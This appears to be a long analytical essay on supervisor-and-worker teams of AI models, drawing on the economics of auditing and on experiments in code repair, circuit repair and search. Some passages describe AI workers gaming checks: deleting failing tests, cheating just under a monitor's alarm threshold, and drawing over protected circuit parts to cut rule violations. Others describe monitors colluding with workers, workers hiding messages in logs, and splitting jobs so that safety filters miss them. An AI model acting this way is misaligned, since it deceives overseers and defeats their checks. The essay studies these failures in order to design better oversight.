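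This arithmetic favours the weak monitor because it uses one detection rate for all misconduct. Suppose the monitor catches 30% because it always recognises a deleted test but never a deliberate security hole. A worker with this information can leave security holes without any risk, even if the monitor reads every session. A monitor capable enough to spot such holes makes leaving them risky even if it reads only one session in ten.

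*Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships* (Kessler, 2000) makes a stronger case for accuracy. In its model, the frequency of checks doesn't matter if the supervisor is honest, or colludes but can only hide evidence. Frequency matters alongside accuracy only if the supervisor can forge evidence.

*How reliable should auditors be?* (1999) gives a more conditional answer, in a model where each increase in an auditor's reliability costs more than the last. If the maximum penalty is high, the best honest auditor is cheap and unreliable. The deterrence condition suggests that this is because a small chance of a very large loss is enough to deter. But the best corruptible auditor is very reliable and very expensive. A builder choosing a monitor should therefore ask first whether it would report what it found, and then how much capability to buy.

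Better information can even reduce a worker's effort. Cowen and Glazer (1996), in *More monitoring can induce less effort*, consider a worker whose pay drops sharply once observed shirking passes a set limit. If the principal measures shirking badly, a cautious worker might stay well below the limit, but with precise measurement the worker can shirk right up to it. A monitor that raises an alarm at a fixed suspicion score creates a similar limit, and a worker that learned the score might cheat a little in every session without triggering the alarm.

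### Who should do the checking

The deterrence condition assumes that the principal keeps checking, and Strausz shows why this is hard to promise. If the worker is certain to be honest, a check costs money and finds nothing, so the principal stops checking. The worker then has no reason to be honest. In the resulting equilibrium, the worker sometimes shirks and the principal usually checks only some of the time.

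Suppose effort costs the worker $10, a check costs the principal $5, and shirking destroys $500 of value on average. By Strausz's formulas, the principal offers a wage of $50, which the worker forfeits if a check finds shirking, and checks 20% of the time. The worker shirks 10% of the time. If a check cost only $1.25, the wage would fall to $25, the principal would check 40% of the time, and the worker would shirk 5% of the time.

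Strausz also compares checking during the work with checking after the result is in. Checking afterwards lets the principal concentrate on failures, but a principal who checks only failures never catches the shirkers who succeed by luck. If half of them do, the penalty has to be twice as large to deter shirking at the same rate of checking. The problem is worse for AI teams, because cheating often produces the apparent success. A worker that deletes the failing test gets a clean test run, and a builder who reads the logs only when tests fail will miss the deletion.

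One solution is to have someone else do the checking. In Strausz's *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship* (1997), the supervisor has the same means of checking as the principal, and nobody can commit to a checking plan. The principal still gains by delegating, for two reasons. The first is that the principal can regulate incentives better. When the principal checks in person, the worker's wage has to motivate both the worker to work and the principal to check, whereas a supervisor can have a separate reward for checking.

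Delegation also lets the principal commit to wages that it couldn't otherwise credibly promise. For example, a principal who has promised a bonus for proven good work has a reason to hide the proof, while a supervisor who doesn't pay the bonus has no such reason. Collusion limits this second advantage, but Strausz (1995), an earlier version of the paper, finds that delegating is still the best choice.

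Mookherjee, in *Delegation as Commitment*, makes a similar argument about tax audits. In this model, the government can commit only to the broad totals of its audit policy, because the public can't verify the details. It can still do as well as a government able to commit to everything if it hands the audits to a manager whose rewards depend on those totals, but not if it commits to the same totals and runs the audits itself.

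The builder of an AI team needs such devices less, because a few lines of code can send a random fifth of all sessions to the monitor whether or not anybody expects to find something. The temptation to skip monitoring returns when people set the budget, because a monitor that has raised no alarms for six months looks like a waste of money, even though it may be why there was nothing to find.

A conflict of interest is probably the better reason to have a separate monitor. In the bug team, a developer might have trained the supervisor to get repairs finished and accepted. If the supervisor reports that a worker cheated, the repair fails. A monitor doesn't have to finish the repair, so the developer can reward it only for accurate reports.

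### Two fallible checkers

Honest checkers make mistakes too, and their arrangement affects which mistakes get through. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of using a pair of checkers. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both approve it; in a polyarchy, it goes ahead if either does. If each checker approves a project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − p)².

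Suppose workers submit 1,000 repairs, 800 good and 200 bad, and each checker approves 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The table also includes a committee of three that decides by majority, where the third checker reads only the repairs on which the first two disagree.

| Arrangement | Bad repairs accepted | Good repairs rejected | Repairs read |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 40 | 80 | 1,000 |
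| Both of two must approve | 8 | 152 | 1,760 |
| Either of two may approve | 72 | 8 | 1,240 |
| Majority of three | 21 | 22 | 2,208 |

The two-checker arrangements differ only when the checkers disagree, which happens for 144 good repairs and 64 bad ones. The polyarchy accepts these repairs and the hierarchy rejects them. Leaving aside the cost of checking, the hierarchy is better if a bad repair does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a good one does good.

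Serious misconduct could easily do that much harm, but it may also be much rarer. If only 20 of the 1,000 repairs were bad, the checkers would disagree about 176 good ones and 6 bad ones. Requiring both approvals would make sense only if a bad repair did about 28 times as much harm as a good one did good. Something like a leaked password might still do that much harm.

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz extend the analysis to any number of checkers and any number of required approvals. A simple majority is best if each checker is as likely to reject good work as to accept bad work, and if accepting everything would on average break even. A stricter rule is best if accepting everything would on average make a loss and the checkers tend to be too lenient. In the table, the majority of three makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single checker, but requires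 a little over twice the reading. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) argues that an organisation with enough checkers in the right arrangement could decide perfectly, as long as each checker did better than chance, and that only the cost prevents this.

This arithmetic multiplies probabilities, which is correct only if the checkers err independently. If the second checker is a copy of the first, it might approve 30 of the 40 bad repairs that the first let through, instead of 8. The builder would then pay for 760 extra readings and get much less protection than the table shows.

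How strict a checker should be also depends on the arrangement it works in. Sah and Stiglitz find that a checker should be stricter in a polyarchy, because nobody will recheck its approvals and the other checker has already rejected some of the work it sees. When the checkers' standards are fixed, a lower share of good projects counts against the polyarchy, but in a worked case where they choose their own standards, the polyarchy does better when most projects are bad. A builder who has tuned a monitor to work alone should therefore tune it again before pairing it with another.

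If only one of the two checkers can be a strong model, placing it first or second involves a trade-off. Sah and Stiglitz point out that accuracy costs more at the first check, because the first checker reads everything, but that a poor first checker rejects good projects before the second can see them. In the example where both must approve, a strong second checker reads 760 repairs instead of 1,000. A cheap first checker should probably be lenient, so that the strong one decides the doubtful cases.

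### Teams without wages

Sah and Stiglitz's results carry over to AI most easily, because they concern errors and don't depend on pay. The results about deterrence and collusion need more care. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies the economics and law of agency to AI systems that act on people's behalf. In one of Kolt's examples, a user tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting from $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify which methods are acceptable, what the agent has to disclose or whether it may pass tasks to other agents.

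Kolt argues that agency theory is good at identifying such problems, which include hidden information, discretion and loyalty. But the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on AI agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale people can't match.

A developer can threaten a model with shutdown or retraining instead of lost wages, but this deters the model only if the threatened action would frustrate its aims and it takes that risk into account when it acts. A worker model whose session will end in ten minutes anyway may have little to lose.

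The deterrence condition still applies during training, even if the model doesn't fear penalties, because reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. Let g be the extra reward that cheating earns, and P the reward that the model loses when the monitor flags it. If γ × (d − f) × P is less than g, cheating earns more on average than not cheating, so training makes it more common. Even if the condition holds on average, training can still favour the kinds of cheating that the monitor misses.

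Penalties could work better on models than on people in one respect. A firm that catches one dishonest employee learns little about the others, but a developer who catches one copy of a model can retrain or withdraw them all. If the monitor has a 5% chance of catching each attempt, and the copies make 100 attempts, the chance that it catches at least one is over 99%. This again assumes that the chances are independent. If the monitor misses one attempt because it can't understand the method, it will probably miss the other 99.

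A monitor can let a worker's misconduct pass without any payment between the models. It may share the worker's blind spots and miss the problem, or it may share the worker's aims and pass a problem it recognises because it favours the same result. The log looks the same in both cases. One partial test is to show the monitor the same misconduct labelled as the work of an unrelated model. If the monitor now raises the alarm, it can recognise the problem, so a blind spot is unlikely to be the explanation.

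A developer can roughly reproduce Tirole's bonus for unfavourable reports in training by rewarding the monitor for flagging cases that later turned out to be misconduct. This might also correct a blind spot in the monitor, but only one that somebody has already noticed. His organisational remedies are easier to copy. A builder can use a monitor from a different developer, start it afresh for each session and give it fixed criteria. Cutting off contact between the two models is harder, because the monitor has to read what the worker writes, and the worker can put a message to the monitor in its log.

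## A strong manager and a cheap coder: experiments in software and circuit repair

Rosen argues that a firm should put its ablest person at the top because good instructions make every subordinate more productive. Liu tests this premise fairly directly on language models with ManagerWorker, a bug-repair system in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 supervises GPT-5-mini, a much weaker model that Liu used on a free tier.

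### From bug report to repair

The bug team in the running example follows Liu's procedure. Several copies of the worker explore the code in parallel, the supervisor writes a plan, and a worker carries it out. After each round of exploration, the supervisor can request another instead of writing the plan, but in the third round it has to write one however unsure it is. The plan gives the cause of the bug, the files to change, the changes themselves and what to leave alone.

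A worker then attempts the repair. It first gets the plan and permission to use its own judgement about the details, because the supervisor has never seen the code and may be wrong about how it is arranged. If the attempt fails or the supervisor rejects it, the supervisor writes corrected instructions that the worker must follow exactly. This can go on for up to three rounds.

The team repaired 32 of 50 bugs when the supervisor's instructions switched from loose to strict. When the instructions stayed loose in every round, it repaired 27, and the worker changed code that had nothing to do with the bug. When they were strict from the start, it repaired 26. The worker then couldn't adapt if the plan was wrong, and eight times it produced no repair at all. The weak model repaired 22 bugs by itself, so a strong supervisor added only four or five repairs when its instructions were loose throughout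 or strict throughout.

### Directing and reviewing

Liu compared the team with three other arrangements on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects. A repair counts if it passes the tests that the bug had broken and doesn't break any others.

| Arrangement | Bugs repaired | Strong-model tokens per bug | Weak-model tokens per bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong supervisor directs weak worker | 124 of 200 (62%) | 6,600 | 60,000 |
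| Strong model alone | 120 of 200 (60%) | 30,000 | 0 |
| Strong supervisor only reviews weak worker | 106 of 199 (53%) | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Weak model alone | 101 of 200 (51%) | 0 | 15,000 |

In the review-only arrangement, the worker chooses its own approach to the bug. The supervisor then sees the changes and a summary of the worker's steps, and either approves the repair or sends comments for another try. This produced only five more repairs than the weak model alone. Adding exploration and planning produced another 18. The supervisor seems to have helped most by telling the worker where to look and what to change before it had settled on an approach.

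This result is slightly worrying for oversight, because an overseer's job is closer to reviewing than to directing. A supervisor that could recognise a wrong repair and explain the problem should have raised the number of bugs fixed by more than five. But Liu doesn't report how many of the failed repairs the supervisor approved, so the supervisor may have missed the errors, or noticed them but been unable to get the worker to correct them.

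The comparison between directing and reviewing was not fully controlled. Liu improved the review-only version twice while testing it. This should have narrowed the gap, but the gap was about as wide in the second hundred bugs as in the first. The full arrangement also gave the worker roughly twice as many tokens, which could explain some of the gain.

Liu's test of a weak supervisor helps with this second problem. When GPT-5-mini filled both roles, the team used even more tokens and repaired 21 of 50 bugs. The team with the strong supervisor repaired 32 of the same 50. The procedure and the worker were the same, so the difference of 11 repairs is probably the study's best evidence that the supervisor's ability matters.

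Liu concludes that a hierarchy without a capability gap makes the results worse, because the team with the weak supervisor repaired 21 of the 50 bugs and the weak model alone repaired 22. But a difference of one bug is well within the variation between identical runs. An early version of the system repaired five of ten bugs in one run and four of the same ten in another. The safer conclusion is that the weak supervisor didn't help, even though the team used about five times as many tokens as the weak model alone.

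The claim that the team matches the strong model is also uncertain. With 200 bugs per arrangement, the margin of error on the difference between two scores is nearly 10 points either way, so the gap between 62% and 60% is too small to interpret, and the team could really be worse than the strong model. The nine-point gap between directing and reviewing is also just within this margin, but the 11-point gap between the team and the weak model alone is outside it.

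This margin is probably too wide, because every arrangement tried the same bugs and comparing the results bug by bug would remove some of the chance variation. Liu reports such a comparison only between the team and the strong model working alone, on 50 bugs. The team repaired 28 of the 29 bugs that the strong model repaired, plus four that it did not.

Finally, Liu estimated the token counts from typical prompts and sessions instead of taking them from bills. If the workers used twice as many tokens as estimated, the price ratio at which the team becomes cheaper than the strong model would rise from about 2.6 to just over 5.

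Liu thinks the arrangement works because it keeps each model close to what its developer trained it to do. Developers mostly train models as single agents that read, reason and edit in one session, so a model given only half of that job tends to go back to doing all of it. This fits the behaviour of the early supervisors that could open files. But none of the experiments changed a model's training, and Liu's comparison of supervisors with and without file access used only five bugs.

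### The same question in circuit repair

Dai and Mohammadi (2026), in *Who Plans, Who Edits?*, tested more models and used a much stricter verifier. Their agents repair analog circuit layouts, the drawings that show where each piece of metal and silicon goes on a chip. Engineers' checking programs test whether each drawing obeys the factory's rules, matches the circuit diagram, and describes a circuit that would still perform as specified.

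In this system, the supervisor decides what to change and the worker turns each instruction into edits from a fixed menu. The system reruns the task's required checking programs after every edit, so a model can fail to repair a layout but can't get a failing one accepted.

The three main tasks were a digital-to-analog converter with missing connections, an amplifier that had lost bandwidth and stability, and an oscillator with missing voltage labels. The models came in three price tiers: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI, and Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic. For some of the arrangements, the table gives the number of successful runs and the cost per repair, including the cost of failed runs.

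| Arrangement | Converter | Amplifier | Oscillator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra alone | 5/5, $1.19 | 3/3, $0.27 | 3/3, $0.19 |
| Sol alone | 5/5, $0.28 | 3/3, $0.11 | 3/3, $0.11 |
| Luna alone | 0/5 | 0/3 | 1/3, $0.08 |
| Astra supervises Luna | 9/10, $0.58 | 4/4, $0.43 | 3/3, $0.58 |
| Luna supervises Astra | 3/5, $2.18 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| Opus alone | 5/5, $0.42 | 3/3, $0.32 | 3/3, $0.07 |
| Haiku alone | 1/5, $2.58 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
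| Opus supervises Haiku | 7/10, $0.72 | 0/4 | 3/3, $0.14 |
| Haiku supervises Opus | 4/5, $0.99 | 0/3 | 2/3, $0.40 |

With a strong supervisor and a cheap worker, 26 of 34 runs succeeded, compared with 9 of 22 when the same models swapped roles. Dai and Mohammadi conclude that the supervisor is the role that needs capability, which agrees with Liu.

But nearly all of the difference comes from the OpenAI pair, where swapping the roles reduced success from 16 of 17 runs to 3 of 11. With Opus and Haiku, success barely changed, from 10 of 17 runs to 6 of 11. Astra costs 50 times as much as Luna per input token, and Opus only four times as much as Haiku, so the capability gap in the second pair may have been too small to matter. Some of Luna's failures as supervisor were also formatting errors. In all three oscillator runs, it twice in a row returned a plan that the software couldn't read.

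A builder choosing between these two arrangements should probably pick the strong supervisor. On every task, though, the cheapest option was a mid-priced model working alone. This was Sol for the converter and the amplifier, and Opus for the oscillator. All four of the mid-priced and expensive models succeeded in every run by themselves. On the converter, Astra and Luna together cost less than Astra alone, but the pair still cost $0.58, compared with $0.28 for Sol alone.

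Dividing the work costs money because both models have to read about the layout, and reading accounted for a median of 81% of the spending on models. Liu didn't test a model between the strong one and the weak one, and a mid-priced model might have beaten ManagerWorker on cost too.

Splitting a job between a supervisor and a worker can also make it harder. The amplifier had two faults, and repairing one could make the other worse. Sol, Opus and Fable repaired it in all 9 runs when working alone, but in only 1 of 10 when supervising a cheap worker. Even when the same strong model filled both roles, with the job still split into separate instructions, only 1 of 7 runs succeeded. A single model that saw all the evidence could make one change that fixed both faults. The exception was Astra, whose plans worked in all four runs with Luna.

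The checking programs detect failed repairs, so a builder can try a cheap arrangement first and use a more expensive one only if the first fails. As with Garicano's expert, the average cost is the price of the first attempt plus the chance that it fails times the price of the second.

Suppose a mid-priced model costs $0.10 and succeeds 75% of the time, and a strong one costs $0.40 and succeeds 90% of the time. Trying the mid-priced model first, and the strong one only if it fails, costs $0.20 on average and, if their failures are independent, succeeds 97.5% of the time.

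Dai and Mohammadi built a controller that applies this reasoning to sequences of up to three attempts and learns the probabilities from experience. They tested it on four tasks sealed beforehand, running each twice. The controller and Astra alone each made 7 of 8 repairs, and Sol alone made 6. The controller cost $0.46 per repair, Astra $0.42 and Sol $0.10. The controller was much cheaper than Astra on three tasks, but lost that advantage on a broken connection that was hard to locate from the available evidence. It had estimated the chance of repairing that fault at above 99.9%, but failed in one of the two runs. The attempts weren't independent, because every model lacked the same information.

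A strict verifier also protects only against the faults it tests for. In an extension of the converter task, the agents had to reduce rule violations. Six of the first seven arrangements drew shapes over protected, factory-supplied parts of the chip, and one cut violations of one rule from 122 to 20 this way. Dai and Mohammadi stopped this without using a stronger model, by adding a check that blocks such edits and dropping the requirement that the agents satisfy that rule.

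### When delegation backfired

The software company Quesma tried a larger team on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks such as compiling a program or recovering a password. Claude Fable 5 supervised, Opus 5 did the work, Sonnet 5 checked it, and Haiku 4.5 gathered information. With five attempts at each task, the team solved 78% and cost $1,178. It ranked seventh on the leaderboard and cost about twice as much as the leading entry, a single model that solved 83.8%.

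On three security tasks, a safety filter blocked every attempt before the worker had done anything. Opus 5 succeeded in all six attempts when Quesma gave it the same tasks directly. Quesma thinks an instruction such as "find the secret" may look more suspicious once the supervisor has removed its context, but couldn't confirm that this was the cause. A filter might also miss a harmful job if the supervisor splits it into instructions that each look innocent.

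Quesma let the supervisor decide when to call the verifier, which it did in 76% of runs. Those runs succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 43% for unreviewed runs. Review can't be credited with the whole gap, because the supervisor mostly called the verifier when it judged the work finished, so the reviewed runs were already going well. The 15 blocked runs probably also went unreviewed, and leaving them out would raise the 43% to about 50%. Liu found much weaker support for review, but its comparison is the better guide to what review adds because it ran the same bugs with and without a reviewer.

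Quesma found that runs in which the supervisor delegated three to five times succeeded 90% of the time and cost $2.41 each, while runs with six or more delegations succeeded half the time and cost $9.51 each. Quesma recommends capping the number of delegations. This would limit the cost, but it might not raise the success rate, because difficult tasks probably cause both the extra delegations and the failures.

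The cost is easier to explain. Opus 5 wrote most of the text and accounted for 58% of the spending, so the team was paying for an expensive worker as well as an expensive supervisor. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the arrangement Liu tested, but it shows that using a strong model in nearly every important role doesn't guarantee a better result than using one model alone. Quesma proposed trying a cheaper worker next.

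### A cheap worker with a strong advisor

Anthropic's advisor arrangement puts the cheap worker in charge and lets it consult a stronger model, much as in Garicano's model, where workers pass hard cases upward. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Advisor tool*, the worker sends an empty request, and Anthropic's software forwards the full record of the session to the advisor, including the instructions, the worker's actions and their results. The advisor has no tools of its own.

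Anthropic published its first results in April 2026. With Opus 4.6 as advisor, Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.7 points higher on a multilingual set of bug repairs than it did alone, and cost 11.9% less per task. An early plan can save money by preventing wasted work, but Sonnet also ran with extended thinking off and a special prompt when it had the advisor, which may explain some of the saving. Haiku 4.5 gained much more on BrowseComp, a test of web research, where an advisor raised its score from 19.7% to 41.2%. Haiku with the advisor still scored lower than Sonnet alone, but cost 85% less.

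Later figures cover newer models on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks. In the podcast episode *Fable 5 as Advisor*, Krohn cites Anthropic's numbers as about 75% for Sonnet 5 alone at $0.75 per task, 84% with Fable 5 as advisor at $1.40, and 92% for Fable 5 alone at over $2. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* puts the pair's cost at 63% of Fable's, which implies about $2.22 per task for Fable alone. Adding the advisor therefore costs about $7 per additional task solved, and switching from the pair to Fable alone costs about $10 per further task solved. If an unsolved task costs the builder much more than $10, the strong model should do all the work.

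Anthropic also recommends the more usual hierarchy. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, Fable 5 directing Sonnet 5 workers reached 96% of Fable's own performance on BrowseComp at 46% of the cost. Anthropic tested the two patterns on different benchmarks, so these figures don't show which is better. It generally advises developers to start with the strongest model alone, because stronger models often need fewer steps and so cost less per task. The circuit experiments only partly support this advice. Opus alone was far cheaper per repair than Haiku alone on the converter, but on every task, each company's mid-priced model working alone was cheaper than its most expensive one.

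The arrangement depends on the worker asking for help at the right time. Anthropic reports that workers tend to ask too rarely on coding tasks. An early reminder to ask raised Haiku 4.5's success rate by about 7 points, had no measurable effect on Sonnet's and slightly lowered Opus's. Reminders can also come too early. On tasks where the worker would normally first ask at step seven or later, a reminder before step two was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points.

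The advisor has one advantage for oversight over Liu's supervisor, which sees only what the workers put in their reports. It reads the whole record, so the worker can't leave anything out. But the worker chooses when to call the advisor, and one that is confidently wrong or deliberately cheating may never do so. A builder can reduce this risk by requiring consultations at fixed points. Anthropic suggests instructing the worker to consult the advisor before committing to an approach and again before declaring the task finished, but this works only if the worker obeys.

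The developer may also be unable to read the advice. When Opus 5.5 is the advisor, Anthropic encrypts its guidance so that the worker receives it as ordinary text but the developer can't read it. A monitor reading the developer's copy of the log would see the worker change its approach but not the advice behind the change. The older Opus 4.8 returns readable advice, so a developer who wants to monitor the consultations may have to accept a weaker advisor.

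## Search agents: strengthen the one who asks or the ones who read

Workers in a search team mainly read, whereas in bug repair and circuit repair they mainly change something. The supervisor breaks a question into smaller ones, the workers look up the answers, and the supervisor usually sees only the short reports they send back. The team can fail because the supervisor asks for the wrong facts or because the workers leave important facts out of their reports. Two studies from 2026 appear to conflict on whether the supervisor or the workers should get the stronger model.

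### An early commercial system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the agents behind Claude's Research feature. A lead agent plans the research and starts several workers, which search in parallel. Each worker has its own context window, so it can read a lot without filling up the lead agent's. The lead agent then decides whether it needs more searches, and a separate agent adds the citations.

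On Anthropic's internal test, Claude Opus 4 directing Sonnet 4 workers did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the search among its workers and found the answers, while Opus 4 alone searched one step at a time and failed.

The team also used far more tokens. Anthropic found that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, the web research test, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the 90% gain may come from reading more. The comparison can't show which role needed the strong model, because Opus was in charge both times.

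### Testing the supervisor and the worker separately

*Think Big, Search Small* (Cai, Zhao and Li, 2026) separates the roles in an experiment. The supervisor divides the user's question into small factual ones, which it can send out in up to four rounds. Each worker receives only one small question, searches a fixed copy of Wikipedia, and returns a short answer with its evidence. A third model writes the final answer using only the original question, the small questions and the workers' reports. This answering model is the same in every run, so any change in the score must come from the asking or the searching.

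The answering model is Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Cai and colleagues rejected a stronger DeepSeek model because it could answer 36.65% of the test questions without searching, compared with 18.58% for Qwen3-32B.

The test has 3,869 questions from five benchmarks, and the main score is exact match, the percentage of final answers that match the reference answer. A team that used a 1.7B model (1.7 billion parameters) for both the supervisor and the workers scored 27.86. Replacing the supervisor with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is about 167 times as large, raised the score by 11.32 points to 39.18. Using the larger model for the workers as well added only 2.59 points, bringing the score to 41.77.

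In one question, the team had to name the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton. DeepSeek, as supervisor, asked who his father was, then who his father's mother was, and the team correctly answered Margaret Montgomerie. The 1.7B supervisor instead asked who Hugh's mother was, and the worker correctly reported Anne Livingstone. The supervisor then asked for her parents. Every fact the worker found was true, but the team's final answer, Helenor Hay, was wrong.

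As with a bad plan in the bug team, the workers' logs would show nothing wrong. To catch the mistake, a checker has to compare the supervisor's questions with what the user asked. This takes very little reading, so even an expensive model could do it cheaply.

### Upgrades of equal size

The gap between 11.32 and 2.59 points depends heavily on which models fill the roles. Cai and colleagues also ran teams with the same model in both roles, so each upgrade can be split into two steps. Every team in the table starts with two 1.7B models and a score of 27.86. The supervisor is upgraded first, then the worker is upgraded to the same model.

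| New model | Score after supervisor upgrade | Score after worker upgrade | Gain from supervisor | Gain from worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.04 | 27.32 | 0.18 | −0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.59 | 31.71 | 1.73 | 2.12 |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.26 | 36.55 | 4.40 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.94 | 36.86 | 6.08 | 2.92 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.18 | 41.77 | 11.32 | 2.59 |

Upgrading theworker to 8B improves the score slightly more than upgrading the supervisor to 8B, and at 14B the two gains are about equal. The supervisor upgrade gains about twice as much as the worker upgrade at 32B, and more than four times as much only with DeepSeek. Nearly half of the supervisor's 11.32-point gain comes from the final step from 32B to DeepSeek.

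That step is also the hardest to interpret, because DeepSeek can already answer so many of the questions from memory. Its instructions forbid guesses in the questions it sends to workers, and it doesn't write the final answer. But a supervisor that has memorised the answer might still write more precise questions, or detect that a report is wrong and send another question. Some of its apparent skill at dividing questions could therefore be memory. GLM-5.1, from a different developer, scored about as well (38.92) when supervising the same 1.7B workers. This makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to DeepSeek, but GLM-5.1 may have memorised many of the answers too.

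The results are good evidence for using the strongest model as supervisor when it is far ahead of the other available models. A builder choosing among models of 8 to 14 billion parameters should probably upgrade both roles. Cai and colleagues didn't test strong workers under a weak supervisor, so it isn't clear how much strong workers can achieve when the supervisor's questions are bad.

### Training a small worker

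Cai and colleagues also improved the worker without making it larger. The 1.7B model searched only once in 99.83% of its assignments, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stronger relative of the Flash model, searched at least twice in about 40%. They trained the small model on 2,168 examples of successful searches. Some examples needed only one search. In the others, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered correctly with two searches but not when limited to one.

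With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as supervisor, the trained worker scored 41.81, about the same as the far larger worker's 41.77, and used 37% fewer tokens. It also matched the larger worker when GLM-5.1 supervised. The training questions came from three of the five benchmarks, though not from the test sets, so the worker had practised on similar material. On the other two, as scored by an AI judge that accepts differently worded correct answers, the trained worker raised the team's score from 54 to 65 on Bamboogle, which supplied only 109 questions, and made almost no difference on PopQA.

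General training in search was less useful. An 8B model that had learned to answer whole questions by itself used 2.2 times as many tokens as the trained 1.7B worker, and its team got the lowest judge score in the comparison. Cai and colleagues think the 8B model planned the task again instead of looking up the one fact it was asked for. Liu's early supervisors, which could open files, similarly drifted back into doing the whole job.

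The trained worker may be easier to trust because it is small, although it learned partly from a stronger model's transcripts. Cai and colleagues did not train the supervisor, but other researchers have trained small supervisors with reinforcement learning.

### What the reader leaves out

He, Narayan and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*. In their main experiments, a small model reads a long document and summarises whatever bears on a question. A second, usually larger model answers the question from the summary alone. They call the first model the "compressor" and the second the "predictor", but "reader" and "answerer" are plainer names.

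One of their five datasets, LongHealth, consists of questions about the medical records of 20 fictional patients. On it, replacing a 1.5B reader with a 7B one from the same family raised accuracy by 60%. Replacing a 70B answerer with a 405B one raised accuracy by at most 12% on LongHealth and at most 1% on a set of company financial reports. On LongHealth, the best teams with a 7B or 8B reader scored 4 percentage points higher than GPT-4o did when it read the full records.

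He and colleagues explain this with information theory. Call the document X, the summary Z and the answer Y. The mutual information I(X;Z) measures how much the summary reveals about the document. The answerer sees only Z, so

I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z)

The answer can't contain more information about the document than the summary did. The companion post *What Does Information Theory Say About Designing Agentic Systems?* explains that even a very large predictor can't recover what the compressor left out.

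To estimate I(X;Z), they take N documents and have the reader write several summaries of each. For every summary z of a document x, they calculate

log p(z | x) − log [average of p(z | x′) over all N documents x′]

and then average the results. Here p(z | x) is the probability that a model would write that summary if it had read that document. A summary vague enough to fit every document equally well scores zero. A summary that could have come only from its own document scores log N, the maximum, which is about 4.3 bits for 20 documents. On LongHealth, the 7B reader's summaries carried 5.4 times as much information per token as the 1.5B reader's and were less than a quarter as long.

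The estimate lets a builder compare readers without running the whole team, and on a set of web pages it correlated well with how easily a model could predict the correct answer. But it measures whether a summary can be matched to its document, and a summary that matches may not contain the answer. In one case, the question was which heart procedure a patient had in May 1995, and the reader summarized his urinary infections in 2020. That summary would be easy to match to his record, so it could score well even though it doesn't answer the question.

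The comparison between 60% and 12% is also uneven, because it sets the low end of the readers' size range against the high end of the answerers'. Accuracy did improve when the answerer grew from 1B to somewhere between 8B and 70B, and levelled off only after that. The comparison of computation also favours large readers. He and colleagues report that the 7B reader needs only 1.3% more computation than the 1.5B one, because it writes so much less. But they calculate this from the tokens the reader writes, and it takes in far more than that. A builder who pays for input tokens would see the bill rise much more.

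The reader's errors matter for oversight because many would be hard to notice. He et al. found that 36.3% of faulty summaries contained a wrong answer, 33.3% contained no answer, and 30.4% left out necessary details. A supervisor can see that an answer is missing and ask again, but may mistake a wrong answer for a good report. For example, one summary gave October 1995 as the date of a patient's first heart disease diagnosis, and the answerer repeated it, although the record showed that he had a heart attack in 1989.

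The same limit applies to a monitor that reads summaries of a worker's log, so improving the summariser may help more than using a stronger monitor.

### Why the two results differ

The answerer in He and colleagues' study has a job closest to that of the third model, which Cai and colleagues held fixed. Its job differs from that of Cai and colleagues' supervisor because, in the document experiments, the user's question goes straight to the reader and no model has to divide it.

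In He and colleagues' last experiment, the large model also acted as supervisor. On 20 research tasks, it planned eight web searches and wrote an instruction for each, small models read and summarised the results, and the large model wrote the report. This time, larger supervisors consistently produced better reports, and larger readers helped too. With GPT-4o as supervisor and a 14B reader, reports scored 2.3% higher than when GPT-4o read the search results itself, at 28.1% of the cost. A 3B reader was enough to reach 99% of GPT-4o's score at 26% of the cost. These costs count the readers as free because a user could run them on a personal computer.

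| | Cai and colleagues | He and colleagues, documents | He and colleagues, research reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who divides the question | Supervisor | Nobody | The large model |
| What the small model reads | Wikipedia passages | Long records and reports | Web search results |
| Rounds of questions | Up to 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Who writes the answer | A fixed third model | The large model | The large model |
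| What helped | Mainly a better supervisor | Mainly a better reader | Both |

The reading was also harder in He and colleagues' document experiments. A LongHealth record is 5,000 to 7,000 words long, and the relevant fact may be a single line in a list of old diagnoses. Cai and colleagues' workers look for one named fact in passages a search engine has already selected.

In most of He and colleagues' tests, the answerer also could not follow up on a poor summary, whereas Cai and colleagues' supervisor could follow up on a poor report. When He and colleagues let a 405B answerer question a 3B reader again, the second round produced more information, but a third added nothing.

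A simple formula shows how the task decides which role matters more. Suppose an answer needs k facts. The supervisor asks the right questions with probability s, and a worker finds and reports each fact with probability r. If the last step never fails, the team is right with probability

s × r^k

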